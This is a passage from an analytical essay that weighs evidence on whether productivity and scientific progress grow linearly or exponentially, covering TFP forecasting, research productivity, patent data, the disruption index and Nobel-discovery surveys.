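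But nearly all of this advantage comes from the size of the year-to-year fluctuations in growth, which shrank over the period as the US economy became calmer. The linear model fits this pattern because its shocks have a constant absolute size, so they become smaller as percentages when TFP rises. The simple exponential model fits worse because it assumes that percentage shocks stay the same size. When *Report likelihood ratios* lets the size of shocks change over time in both models, the ratio falls from 50 to 1.56. If the two models start out equally likely, that gives the linear model a 61% chance.

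The post also compares the models on centuries of British data, allowing each the same number of breaks. The comparison favors the exponential model by a factor of 3,742, but the post's author warns that a fitting error is more likely than a result that extreme.

Callum Jones, David López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, ran a fuller test. They first calculate how long it takes to tell the models apart. If TFP starts at 1 and initially grows at rate g, the exponential forecast exceeds the linear one after t years by e^(gt) − 1 − gt. With 2% growth, this gap takes about ten years to reach 0.02, twice a typical measurement error of 1%. They therefore judge the models mainly on ten-year forecasts.

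TFP rises each year by a trend amount in the additive model and by a trend percentage in the exponential model, plus a random shock in both. Both trends can drift. Every year from 1890, each model assigns probabilities to the possible levels of TFP ten years later, and it scores better the more probability it gave to the actual outcome. Bayes' rule then converts the difference between the models' total scores into a probability that the additive model is the better of the two.

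The analysis starts by giving the additive model a 10% probability. The probability stays near 10% until about the 1970s, because growth before the First World War was too slow to separate the models and neither model predicted the jump in the 1930s. It then climbs to almost 100% by 2022. The analysis deliberately slows this climb by treating a lead that would normally mean odds of 20 to 1 as odds of only about 2 to 1, because ordinary noise can easily produce such a lead.

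Another test addresses the objection about fluctuations by letting the size of shocks change three times in each model. The probability still ends up close to 100%. In a simpler check that uses only each model's central forecast and ignores the predicted spread, the additive model's average squared error for the US is less than half the exponential model's. So the result doesn't come only from the assumptions about noise. But the probability likely overstates the evidence, because forecasts made in successive years cover mostly the same decade, and one bad decade therefore counts against a model many times.

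A probability near 100% also means only that the line is more probable than one particular alternative. Jones and colleagues say there are "models with weaker convexity that we could not reject". In the general form dA/dt = kAⁿ, n = 0 gives a straight line and n = 1 gives an exponential. A curve with n = 0.2, matched to the same points in 1947 and 1983, is only about 3% above the line in 2019, which is roughly the size of a typical one-year shock.

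That uncertainty doesn't help the case for a singularity. With any exponent below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as technology improves, so doubters can reject constant percentage growth without showing that growth is exactly linear. There is good evidence against constant percentage growth in US TFP since the 1930s.

In July 2026, Jones and colleagues narrowed their claim in a new version of the paper. The February abstract had reported strong evidence for additive growth "across countries and time periods". The July abstract calls growth "conditionally additive", limits the strong claim to the US and describes the series from other countries as consistent with that pattern. The February results already had exceptions. Ireland, where GDP is a poor guide to domestic income, didn't fit, and China's record was ambiguous because its growth changed sharply around 1980.

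The paper also compares its models with professional forecasts, on the grounds that forecasters have an incentive to use whatever works. Ten-year forecasts of US output per hour from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, once converted to TFP, match the additive model much better than the exponential one. Most forecasts by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers do too. The exceptions are some optimistic ones published between 2017 and 2021.

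This is weaker support than it seems. If TFP starts out growing 1% a year, it rises 10.5% over ten years with compounding and 10% with constant yearly increases, a difference too small to tell which curve a forecaster has in mind. The forecasts mainly show that people expected slower growth than the exponential model predicted, as they would if they had simply looked at recent figures.

### Recent productivity figures and AI

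In practice, forecasters follow recent figures closely. *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*, by N. Kundan Kishor, an economist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, compares three decades of the survey with actual growth. From 1992 to 1998, the median forecast for growth in output per hour over the next ten years stayed at 1.5% a year, but actual growth was between 2.1% and 2.7%. Forecasters had raised their estimate to 2.5% by 2004, just before growth fell to 1.3%.

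The median was down to 1.3% in February 2023, in the first survey after ChatGPT's release. It began to rise a year later and reached 1.8% in early 2026. Over ten years, the difference between 1.3% and 1.8% adds up to about 5% more output per hour. That is a substantial gain, but far smaller than an intelligence explosion would produce. Growth of 1.8% a year would also be slower than recent growth. In the third quarter of 2026, US output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, as The Tribune reported in *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It had grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

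TFP shows less sign of a revival than output per hour. FRED's annual series for the two, as of March 2026, diverge.

| Year | Growth in output per hour | Growth in TFP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 2022 | −1.6% | −1.1% |
| 2023 | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.8% |

More capital per hour and a more skilled workforce account for the difference. In 2025, they contributed more to growth in output per hour than TFP did. Data centres count as capital, so heavy spending on AI can raise output per hour without raising TFP. The 0.8% for 2025 is close to the 0.9% that Philippon's postwar line implies, but the average for 2023 to 2025 is 1.3%. Three years are too few to show whether the US has moved to a steeper line, especially just after a pandemic.

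The figures are also provisional. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of annual growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, largely because people had worked fewer hours than it had thought. It later cut its figure for the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8% to 0.3%, as Quartz (2026) reported, and raised its figure for the second quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%. Larger corrections can take years. Kishor notes that the first estimate of productivity growth in 1996, when the internet was spreading, was 0.8%, and that the revised figure is 2.7%.

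By late 2026, AI had not made productivity grow at anything close to an explosive rate. An extra half a percentage point of growth a year from AI could easily go unnoticed in these numbers, and so could the start of a new break. Philippon calculates that someone using his forecasting method on British data would not have recognised the 1830 break until about 1850.

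## How much research each advance takes

Productivity figures measure what research produces, but not how much research it took. As with chips, a trend can stay steady while the effort needed to sustain it rises greatly.

### The research equation

Economists who study growth often relate research to progress with one equation:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much adding researchers raises growth. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. If researchers often duplicate one another's work, λ is lower, and if it is 0.5, doubling growth takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β (beta) measures diminishing returns. If β is 1, the same researchers produce half the percentage growth once technology has doubled.

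In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a model that later won him a Nobel Prize. In it, λ is 1 and β is 0, so growth depends only on the number of researchers. If a million researchers improve technology by 2% a year, they can do so forever, and two million improve it by 4% a year. Romer considered whether discoveries get harder, but he saw no evidence of it in recent history.

Charles Jones, later a co-author of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, objected in 1995 that the number of researchers had risen enormously but the growth rate had not. In his own model, β is positive, so a fixed number of researchers still makes progress, but the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. If β is 1, they add the same amount every year (linear growth), and if β is 3, they add less each year.

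In Jones's model, steady technology growth requires ever more researchers, because S^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. If λ is 1, β is 3 and technology grows by 1.5% a year, research effort must grow by 4.5% a year, doubling about every 15 years. If the number of researchers grows by only 1% a year, technology growth eventually settles at a third of a percent a year.

Romer came to agree. In a 2018 interview, he said that his model predicted "much too fast an acceleration in the rate of growth" as the number of researchers rose (quoted in Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*).

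### What Bloom and colleagues measured

To measure research effort in the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues divide national investment in intellectual property products by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This investment is mostly R&D, but it also includes software, music, books and films.

Measured this way, US research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year. Under Romer's equation, growth in total factor productivity (TFP) should have become 23 times as fast. Instead, it slowed somewhat, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Rising effort accounts for a factor of 23, and slower growth for the remaining factor of less than 2.

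Defenders of Romer's approach argued that national figures like these could reflect a growing number of products rather than less productive researchers. If an economy goes from 10 products to 100, with 10 researchers on each, the total number of researchers rises tenfold, but each product can still improve as fast as before. To test this explanation, Bloom and colleagues looked at individual products, diseases and companies.

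| Area | Output | Yearly fall in research productivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US economy | Growth in TFP | 5.1% |
| Computer chips | Percentage growth in transistors per chip | 6.8% |
| Corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | Percentage growth in yields | about 5% |
| Cancer and heart disease | Years of life saved | about 5% |
| Publicly traded companies | Growth of the company | about 10% |

The number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year, while the number of researchers needed for each doubling rose 18-fold. In medicine, research productivity fell by a factor that ranged from 1.2 for one disease to 25 for another. It also fell in more than 85% of the companies studied. Bloom and colleagues trust the company data less than the case studies, but the companies are less likely to be special cases.

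The reverse objection is that every product line eventually stops yielding advances, but new ones keep appearing, as electric power followed steam and semiconductors followed both. Case studies can't rule this out, but the national figures can, at least if total factor productivity (TFP) is a fair measure of progress, because they include whatever the new product lines contributed.

These results also give a rough size for β. If λ is 1, β is the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of technology. For chips that is 6.8 divided by 35, or about 0.2. For the US economy it is 4.3 divided by an average TFP growth of about 1.5, or roughly 3. So doubling the number of transistors on a chip raises the effort needed to sustain the same percentage growth by only about 15%, while doubling TFP raises it eightfold. Research productivity fell quickly in chips mainly because chips improved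 so fast. (The comparison doesn't mean that chip researchers are better at their jobs. Doubling the transistors on a chip is worth far less to an economy than doubling its TFP.)

If λ is below 1, some of the apparent diminishing returns come from researchers duplicating work. With a λ of 0.5, the same US figures give a β of about 1.4 rather than 3. The totals alone don't show how much of the diminishing returns comes from rising difficulty and how much from duplication.

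A positive β is also the net effect of harder problems and better tools. The blog Nintil points out that the particle accelerators at CERN are far more complex than Marie and Pierre Curie's laboratory, but the people who built them had computers and better materials. Nintil has no good explanation for why difficulty should grow faster than the tools improve.

### New drugs per dollar

Drug development is a well-known example of falling research productivity. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated that the number of new drugs approved in the US per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of R&D had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly 80-fold fall. They called the trend Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards.

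The output here is a count of new drugs, so the fall doesn't depend on measuring progress in percentages. But a cure and a minor improvement count equally, and not all of the fall reflects harder science. Scannell and colleagues also blamed stricter regulators and the difficulty of improving on old drugs that work well and cost little. Scannell and other colleagues reported in 2020 that the fall had stopped around 2010.

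Drug companies can also make up for a shortage of one kind of idea by using another. Fort and colleagues cite research finding that companies are discovering new functional groups of molecules more slowly but are compensating with drugs that combine known groups.

### Percentages or absolute amounts

In *Must-Read*, a short post about an early draft by Bloom and colleagues, the economist Brad DeLong (2017) questioned whether the chip results should surprise anyone. The draft put the increase in researchers at 25-fold rather than 18-fold. By DeLong's count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, reaching about 32 million times its original level. It seemed natural to him that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density took 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling. Each researcher on the later doubling added over a million times as much density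 as each researcher on the first.

Guzey and colleagues make a similar calculation from transistor counts. The number of transistors added to a chip each year was about 1.16 million times as large in 2014 as in 1971. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose by a factor of 64,197 over that period. If each idea adds a fixed percentage, it fell by a factor of 18. Both results use the same transistor data, so the data can't show which definition of an idea is right.

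The right measure depends on the question. Someone who predicts that chips will keep doubling every two years needs to know how much research a doubling takes, and that has clearly risen. Bloom and colleagues accept that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. But the 18-fold rise was spread over about 20 doublings between 1971 and 2014, judging by transistor counts, so each doubling took only about 15% more researchers than the one before.

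For the US economy, the choice between percentages and absolute amounts matters much less. TFP has risen by roughly constant amounts since the 1930s, while research effort has grown 23-fold, so the absolute gain per unit of effort has fallen by a similar factor. Bloom and colleagues argued in their reply to Guzey and colleagues that if even linear growth takes exponentially more research, exponential growth is certainly getting harder.

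The evidence from crop yields is less clear. The OECD uses corn to explain the dispute. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. That is a gain of 1.5% on a yield of 100 bushels, but only 1% on a yield of 150. Research productivity therefore fell by a third when measured by percentage growth. It didn't fall at all when measured in bushels, so a farmer might reasonably say that progress had become no harder.

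Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues define progress inconsistently, counting percentage gains for chips, crops and TFP but years of life for medicine, because life expectancy has risen by fairly steady amounts. If economists always pick the measure that makes past progress look steady, measured research productivity will fall whenever the number of researchers rises, regardless of the actual pace of progress.

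This is a fair criticism of the claim that one consistent method gives the same answer everywhere, but it weakens the medical result less. When Guzey and colleagues recalculate that result with percentage gains in life expectancy, research productivity still falls, by a factor of 1.9. They get an increase, by a factor of 1.2, only by assuming that each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last, on the grounds that the risk of death climbs steeply with age. But if that assumption is right, progress in life expectancy is getting harder in the sense most patients would care about.

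### How good the measurements are

TFP is the weakest part of the national calculation because it reflects much besides technology. Guzey and colleagues note that it fell by about 2% in the US between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. TFP also barely captures free products. When Wikipedia replaced printed encyclopedias, readers gained a much larger reference work, but measured output fell because they didn't pay for Wikipedia.

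But missing innovation could explain the trend only if official figures miss a much larger share of innovation now than they did in the 1930s. If true TFP growth in the 2000s was three times the measured rate and the older figures are right, research productivity fell 14-fold instead of 41-fold. True growth would have to be 41 times the measured rate for there to have been no fall.

Effort is also hard to measure, even for chips. Only about 10% of the patents that Intel received in the 2010s were for semiconductors, so counting all of its R&D overstates the effort behind Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues' narrower estimate, which adjusts for this, gives an 8-fold rise in research effort instead of 18-fold. Guzey and colleagues show that a few more assumptions could turn the rise into a fall. For example, they suppose that half of the remaining semiconductor research was for other uses, such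 as solar cells, and that chip researchers became only a quarter as productive because talented engineers moved into software. They present this as hypothetical and consider it implausible that the number of researchers per doubling stayed constant.

Nintil tested whether one inefficient company could explain the result. Intel dominates the industry's R&D spending, and its budget grew 6.7-fold from 1996 to 2015, while its rival AMD's grew 2.4-fold. AMD's processors then improved much faster than Intel's. So Nintil left both out and counted only the equipment makers and TSMC, which manufactures chips that other companies design. Their spending rose about 15.6-fold between 1995 and 2015. Dividing that by the 1.9-fold rise in skilled wages gives a rise in research effort of about 8-fold.

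That is a faster yearly increase than the 18-fold rise over 43 years. Some of the increase probably reflects the growth of TSMC, which was young in 1995 and later took over manufacturing from other companies. Still, Nintil found no plausible choice of companies or price adjustment that left research productivity constant.

The quality of researchers is harder to adjust for. Bloom and colleagues assume that less talented researchers earn less, so that dividing R&D spending by a typical skilled wage corrects for differences in talent. But pay may not vary enough with talent for this to work. Guzey and colleagues give the example of Steve Wozniak, who earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, the year he co-founded Apple. That was 22% more than the $20,516 earned by the average man with a college degree, but most people would say Wozniak's advantage in designing computers was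 much larger than 22%.

Fort and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu that attributes part of the decline to who becomes a researcher. When research is a small profession, it attracts mainly the people best suited to it. As it expands, it draws in people who would have been relatively better at other work, so output per researcher falls even if ideas are no harder to find. Ekerdt and Wu show that such a decline stops once the share of people doing research stops rising.

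This explanation implies a less bleak future than a high β does, because average researcher quality would stop falling once the workforce stopped growing. But past growth would still have depended on recruiting ever more people. The explanation also can't easily account for the whole fall in research productivity. Even if less suited recruits had halved average ability since the 1930s, a fall of about 20-fold would remain unexplained.

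### Patents per dollar of research

Bloom and colleagues compare research effort directly with economic growth, so their calculation can't show whether researchers are finding fewer ideas or each idea leads to less growth. Fort and colleagues separate the two by using patents to represent ideas. They matched US patents to confidential Census Bureau records of private US employers from 1977 to 2021. The combined records show the same overall pattern as before, with inflation-adjusted R&D spending roughly tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat.

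But patents per dollar of R&D rose by about half. Fort and colleagues found that citations by other companies were also higher per dollar of R&D at the end of the period than at the start. The same was true of "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Breakthroughs surged during the personal computer and internet boom, then dropped sharply before starting to recover.

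Earlier research had found that patents per dollar were falling, and Fort and colleagues find the same when they look only at publicly traded companies. But those companies have become less representative, as their share of US patents fell from 63% to 55%. Manufacturers' share fell from over 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s, and companies in software, professional services and wholesale trade gained much of that share.

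The comparison of patents with R&D spending covers only companies in the government's R&D surveys. These companies account for around 60% of patents, and the range of companies surveyed changed over time. Fort and colleagues therefore also measured research effort by the payroll of research labs and other professional workplaces.

Next they estimated how a company's patents change when its R&D changes. In the late 1970s, doubling R&D was associated with about 20% more patents. By 2012 to 2016, it was associated with about 40% more, as the elasticity of patents to R&D rose from 0.26 to 0.48. Companies still run into diminishing returns when they expand their research, but less sharply than before. These are correlations, and something else could have raised both R&D and patents, though its effect would have had to grow stronger over time to produce the trend.

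A third test is whether companies patent less than would be expected from their research effort. Fort and colleagues ran it 18 times with different measures of patents, research effort and companies, and found a clear long-run decline in only two cases. One of those was the most obvious comparison, the number of patents against R&D spending, and they acknowledge that it gives some support to the view that patentable ideas are getting harder to find. Their measures of patent quality don't show the same decline.

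The study also found that the link between patents and growth has strengthened. From 1977 to 1982, an extra 10 percentage points of growth in a company's stock of patents was associated with 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker. From 2012 to 2017, the figure was 3.7 points. This partly answers the concern that patent offices now approve weaker ideas, because the link should have weakened if patents had become worthless.

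Company growth unrelated to the companies' own patents has declined. Fort and colleagues find that, after accounting for patents, company size and age, growth in sales per worker rose until the early 1990s and then fell back to about its starting level. In their breakdown of total sales growth, patents continued to contribute a few percentage points every five years, but the effect of factors other than patents and employment turned slightly negative after 2007.

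Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may now benefit less from one another's ideas. The largest companies' share of breakthrough patents fell in the 1990s and then recovered to about 70%, which could mean they have become better at keeping rivals from using their inventions. Changes in competition or regulation could also slow growth without making discoveries harder. Fort and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

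The main limitation is that patents cover only some ideas. Companies keep others secret, and many scientific discoveries and better ways of running a business are never patented. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas could be the more important source of growth and could be getting harder to find.

Fort and colleagues' results also conflict less with those of Bloom and colleagues than the title *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* suggests. Fort and colleagues measure new patents per dollar, whereas Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per researcher. In the research equation with λ equal to 1, each researcher finds α × A^(1−β) new ideas, which rises with A whenever β is below 1. With a β of 0.5, for example, each researcher finds more ideas as knowledge grows, but steady percentage growth still takes more and more researchers. So rising patents per dollar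 can't show that Romer's β of 0 is right.

They do count against the β of about 3 that the US productivity figures imply. If patents are a reasonable measure of ideas, much of the fall in research productivity has happened after the research was done, as new ideas spread through the economy.

### How much of premise 2 holds

Premise 2 in the doubters' argument is that each advance takes more knowledge and more work than the last. The evidence that it takes more work is strong if an advance means a fixed percentage improvement. Even the critics think each doubling of chip density takes more researchers than it used to. US productivity gains also take more research effort than they used to, whether measured in percentages or absolute amounts, though some of that effort may be making up for weaker competition or less suitable recruits. The premise is doubtful if an advance means a single new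 idea, because companies now get more patents for the money they spend on research.

Percentage improvements matter most for a singularity, because an intelligence explosion would require repeated doublings. The published version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* estimates that the US must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth steady. Machines would therefore have to halve people's share of the work every 13 years to keep the amount of human work constant. If progress sped up, that share would have to halve faster, because difficulty in the research equation rises with the level of technology rather than with time.

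## Whether more scientific papers mean more scientific progress

Most scientific results appear in papers rather than patents, and the number of papers has grown exponentially for centuries. Papers don't all contribute equally, so this growth is not by itself good evidence of exponential progress. A thousand papers might contain a hundred distinct ideas and one discovery that scientists still care about fifty years later. Distinct ideas are harder to count than papers, and there is no agreed way to measure the importance of a discovery.

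### How fast the literature grows

Derek de Solla Price, who pioneered the counting of scientific papers in the 1950s and 1960s, held that science grows at a rate proportional to its size. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, tested this with four databases, the oldest going back to the 17th century. They estimate that the total number of publications has grown by 4.1% a year, doubling every 17.3 years, though the rate varied a good deal between periods.

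| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1675 to 1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815 to 1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881 to 1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952 to 2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

At the most recent growth rate, the scientific literature grew about 26-fold between 1952 and 2018. An exponential curve fits the whole record better than an S-curve, although Price expected growth to level off eventually because money and people are limited.

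Most of the growth in papers seems to come from having more scientists. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study of more than 40,000 researchers by Fanelli and Larivière, which found that individual scientists publish no more papers than they did a century ago, after adjusting for the rising number of co-authors. The number of papers is therefore closer to a measure of research effort than of progress.

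### Counting ideas in titles

In *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, Milojević (2015) tried to measure how many different things scientists study, independent of how many papers they publish. She used the titles of about 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine. Her software splits each title into phrases, ignores general words such as "study" and "effect", and keeps at most the last three words of each phrase. For example, "low temperature scanning tunneling microscopy" counts as "scanning tunneling microscopy". She then counts the distinct phrases in a batch of 10,000, which comes from about 3,000 articles. Because the batch size is fixed, a year with more papers doesn't automatically get a higher count.

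The number of articles published each year rose between a hundredfold and a thousandfold over the periods Milojević studied, but the number of different phrases per batch of articles, her measure of the range of topics, rose only by "a factor of few". American physicists published about 80% fewer papers during the Second World War, yet the range of topics didn't shrink. In the 1970s the number of physics papers didn't grow, but the range of topics grew faster than at any other time. She concludes that publications grow exponentially while the range of topics expands "on linear scales".

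Her results are good evidence that one can't infer the breadth of science from the number of papers. They are weaker evidence that ideas accumulate linearly, because she measures how varied research is at one time rather than how many ideas scientists have had in total. She counts the different phrases in each batch of 10,000 without reference to earlier batches, so a field that replaced all its old topics with the same number of new ones would show no growth. The count also can't exceed 10,000, so a field that started with 3,000 different phrases could rise little more than threefold however many ideas it produced.

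Results based on paper titles also depend on how variety is measured. *Combining keyphrase extraction and lexical diversity to characterize ideas in publication titles* (2022) repeats vocabulary specialists' advice to use several measures rather than one.

### The disruption index

Citations offer a way to get at what a paper did to its field. If scientists cite a new paper and stop citing the work it was based on, it has probably replaced that work. If they go on citing both, it has probably added to it. The disruption index (or CD index) turns this into a number:

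index = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Of the papers published in the next five years, F cite the new paper but none of its references, B cite both, and R cite only its references. The index runs from −1 to 1.

| Example | F | B | R | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A paper that mostly replaces earlier work | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| A paper that mostly adds to earlier work | 2 | 6 | 2 | −0.4 |
| The replacing paper, if it had a much longer reference list | 6 | 2 | 32 | 0.1 |
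| The replacing paper, if the database has lost its references | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*The decline of disruptive science and technology* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2021) gives Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which displaced earlier models, a disruptiveness score of 0.62. It gives Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper on calculating the structure of electrons, which built on established theorems, a score of −0.22. Both papers led to Nobel Prizes, so a low score doesn't mean that a paper is unimportant.

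The study became famous when *Nature* published it in 2023. That version covers 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Between 1945 and 2010, the average index for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. Between 1980 and 2010, the average for patents fell from 0.38 to 0.03 in drugs and medicine and from 0.30 to 0.06 in computers and communications.

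These are averages over a rapidly growing literature. Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents produced each year stayed nearly constant over the decades. If so, disruptive work accumulates roughly linearly while the number of papers grows exponentially.

As a check that doesn't use citations, they divided the number of different words in titles by the total number of words. This ratio fell by 76.5% to 88% for papers, depending on the field. But Milojević had warned that the ratio depends strongly on the amount of text, which grew enormously for titles. When she held the amount of text fixed, variety rose.

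### The dispute over missing references

A paper with no recorded references gets the highest possible disruptiveness score as soon as anyone cites it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that such records produced most of the decline in scores. The original averages included 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1, but a bug in plotting software left them off the charts of how scores were distributed. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

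They looked up a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents that scored 1 on the index and had no references in the databases. Of these, 93 papers and 98 patents did cite earlier work. Records without references are more common in earlier years, so the average index would fall as record-keeping improved, even if science didn't change. In another test, they shuffled citations at random but kept the number of references in each paper the same. The average index fell almost exactly as it had in the real data.

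*Nature* published the critique and a reply on 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. The critique's title was milder by then, claiming only that these errors "can partially drive" the decline. Vincent Ginis, the critique's lead researcher, said in a statement from Vrije Universiteit Brussel that the correction doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking either.

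Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reply in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, objecting to the critics' main database, the free SciSciNet. About a fifth of the records they could match were not research. These included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books, which one would not expect to cite anything. The original study used the Web of Science, a commercial database, which contained 48 of the critics' 100 sampled papers and had the references for 45 of them.

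The objection to the sample is fair, but it doesn't settle the question, because the 972,161 papers with a score of 1 came from the Web of Science data. But removing them all may go too far, since some could be real breakthroughs.

The most useful result comes from a test that both sides can accept. Park and colleagues ran their critics' statistical model, which adjusts separately for papers without references, on the original data. The index for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They call this fall large because it is close to the difference between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). But it is less than a quarter of the original fall in the physical sciences, and such a small difference between average and Nobel-winning papers also suggests that the index is a poor guide to importance. The index for patents fell by 0.155, roughly half the original decline.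 The original estimates were therefore much too high, but a smaller decline probably remains.

Longer reference lists can also lower the index, because later papers are then more likely to cite something on the list. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that this explains the reported decline in disruptiveness. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports that when they adjusted for it, they found that disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015. However, their data start in 1995, after the steepest part of the decline.

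*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline in disruptiveness. The team includes all three researchers who wrote the original study, and many of the studies use the same index, so the list doesn't amount to 105 independent confirmations. The studies that don't use citations are more informative. One used the text of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found that cars, mobile phones and Japanese woodblock prints became less disruptive. But the first mobile phones in a dataset have few predecessors to resemble, so a measure based on similarity may start high and fall for that reason alone. The paper also lists exceptions where disruptiveness rose, including fetal surgery and AI research after 2014.

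The missing references also cast doubt on the finding that the number of highly disruptive papers has stayed constant. If many older papers scored high only because the database lacked their references, the true number has grown. But the remaining decline in the average score suggests that the number hasn't kept pace with the exponential growth of the literature, which doubles every 14 years.

### Comparing Nobel discoveries

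A more direct way to measure importance is to ask scientists. In 2018 Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen showed physicists, chemists and life scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own fields and asked which was more important. A physicist might choose between the Compton effect, which won in 1927, and giant magnetoresistance, which won in 2007. Collison and Nielsen then calculated how often each decade's discoveries beat those from other decades.

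Physicists gave their highest ratings to discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s, when quantum mechanics was developed. In chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the second half of the 20th century were rated higher than those from the first half. Clancy, in *Science is getting harder*, sees no clear trend within that second half. He thinks even this is consistent with science getting harder, because the number of papers and scientists rose so much.

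The comparison stops at the end of the 1980s because, by 2018, only three physics discoveries made since 1990 had won a Nobel Prize, too few to rate. Clancy reports that before the 1970s about 90% of Nobel Prizes went to work published in the previous twenty years, but by 2015 the figure was closer to 50%. Recent discoveries may be less impressive, or, as UnHerd suggests, Nobel committees may now wait longer to see which ones matter.

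The survey has other weaknesses. Older discoveries have had more time to prove useful and enter the textbooks the respondents learned from. The science prizes cover only physics, chemistry and medicine, so they miss most of computer science. A physicist who moved into a more promising new field would also drop out of the comparison. Choosing between pairs also only ranks the discoveries. If physicists prefer discoveries from the 1920s 60% of the time, we don't know whether they consider them slightly more important or ten times as important.

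The survey can't measure how many important discoveries there are, because the number of prizes each year is roughly fixed. But if the number of important discoveries had grown tenfold, committees could have picked from a much larger field and the winners should have become more impressive, which physicists don't think happened.

### What "linear" means for science

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet argued from general impressions that science advances linearly even though its resources grow exponentially. He estimated that the number of scientists doubled every 50 years between 1500 and 1900 and rose about tenfold every 50 years in the 20th century. Yet he doubted that physicists made more progress between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. He argued that the first people in a field make the big, easy discoveries, and that rising difficulty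 then cancels out the growth in resources.

He illustrates this with a simulation of a field containing 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 units of effort each and choose the discoveries that give them the most total impact. On average, the first researcher achieves 801 units of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

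This shows diminishing returns, but it doesn't produce linear progress. The running totals of 801, 1,111 and 1,357 are close to what they would be if total impact grew with the square root of total effort (801, 1,133 and 1,387), so that four times the effort gave twice the impact. Exponentially growing effort would then still produce exponential progress, at half the growth rate, until the good discoveries ran out and progress stopped. For linear progress, every doubling of total effort would have to add the same amount of impact. Chollet assumes that growing resources and rising difficulty cancel out in this way. He says he has no data for this, but he later added a note that Collison and Nielsen's article supplies it.

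He reasons similarly about an AI that improves itself. He assumes that each gain is smaller than the last by a constant factor, as in Walsh's example of a system that never more than doubles its intelligence, so progress dwindles unless the AI gets exponentially more computing power. But most of this conclusion follows from the assumption that gains shrink.

Calling scientific progress linear also requires a unit of progress. Chollet says that we didn't understand physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940, but it isn't clear what understanding something 50 times better would mean. The scale matters too, as it does with transistors. If physicists cut the error in some measurement tenfold every decade, the number of reliable decimal places grows only linearly. Milojević points out that textbooks and graduate courses haven't grown exponentially, but they couldn't have, because students have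 only so many years to study.

The claim makes most sense if progress is measured by the number of comparably important discoveries per year. By that measure, linear growth fits the Nobel survey fairly well for chemistry and medicine since 1950, and physics may have done worse. This modestly supports the doubters' claim about pace, though the survey relies on opinions about a few dozen prizes. The evidence for exponential growth in papers is much larger, with millions of records, but it counts papers rather than important discoveries.

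### AI tools and the range of research

If papers are a poor measure of progress, a tool that helps scientists write more of them may not speed up science. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared natural scientists who use AI in their research with those who don't. Those who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations and became team leaders 1.37 years earlier. But the range of topics that scientists study as a group narrowed.

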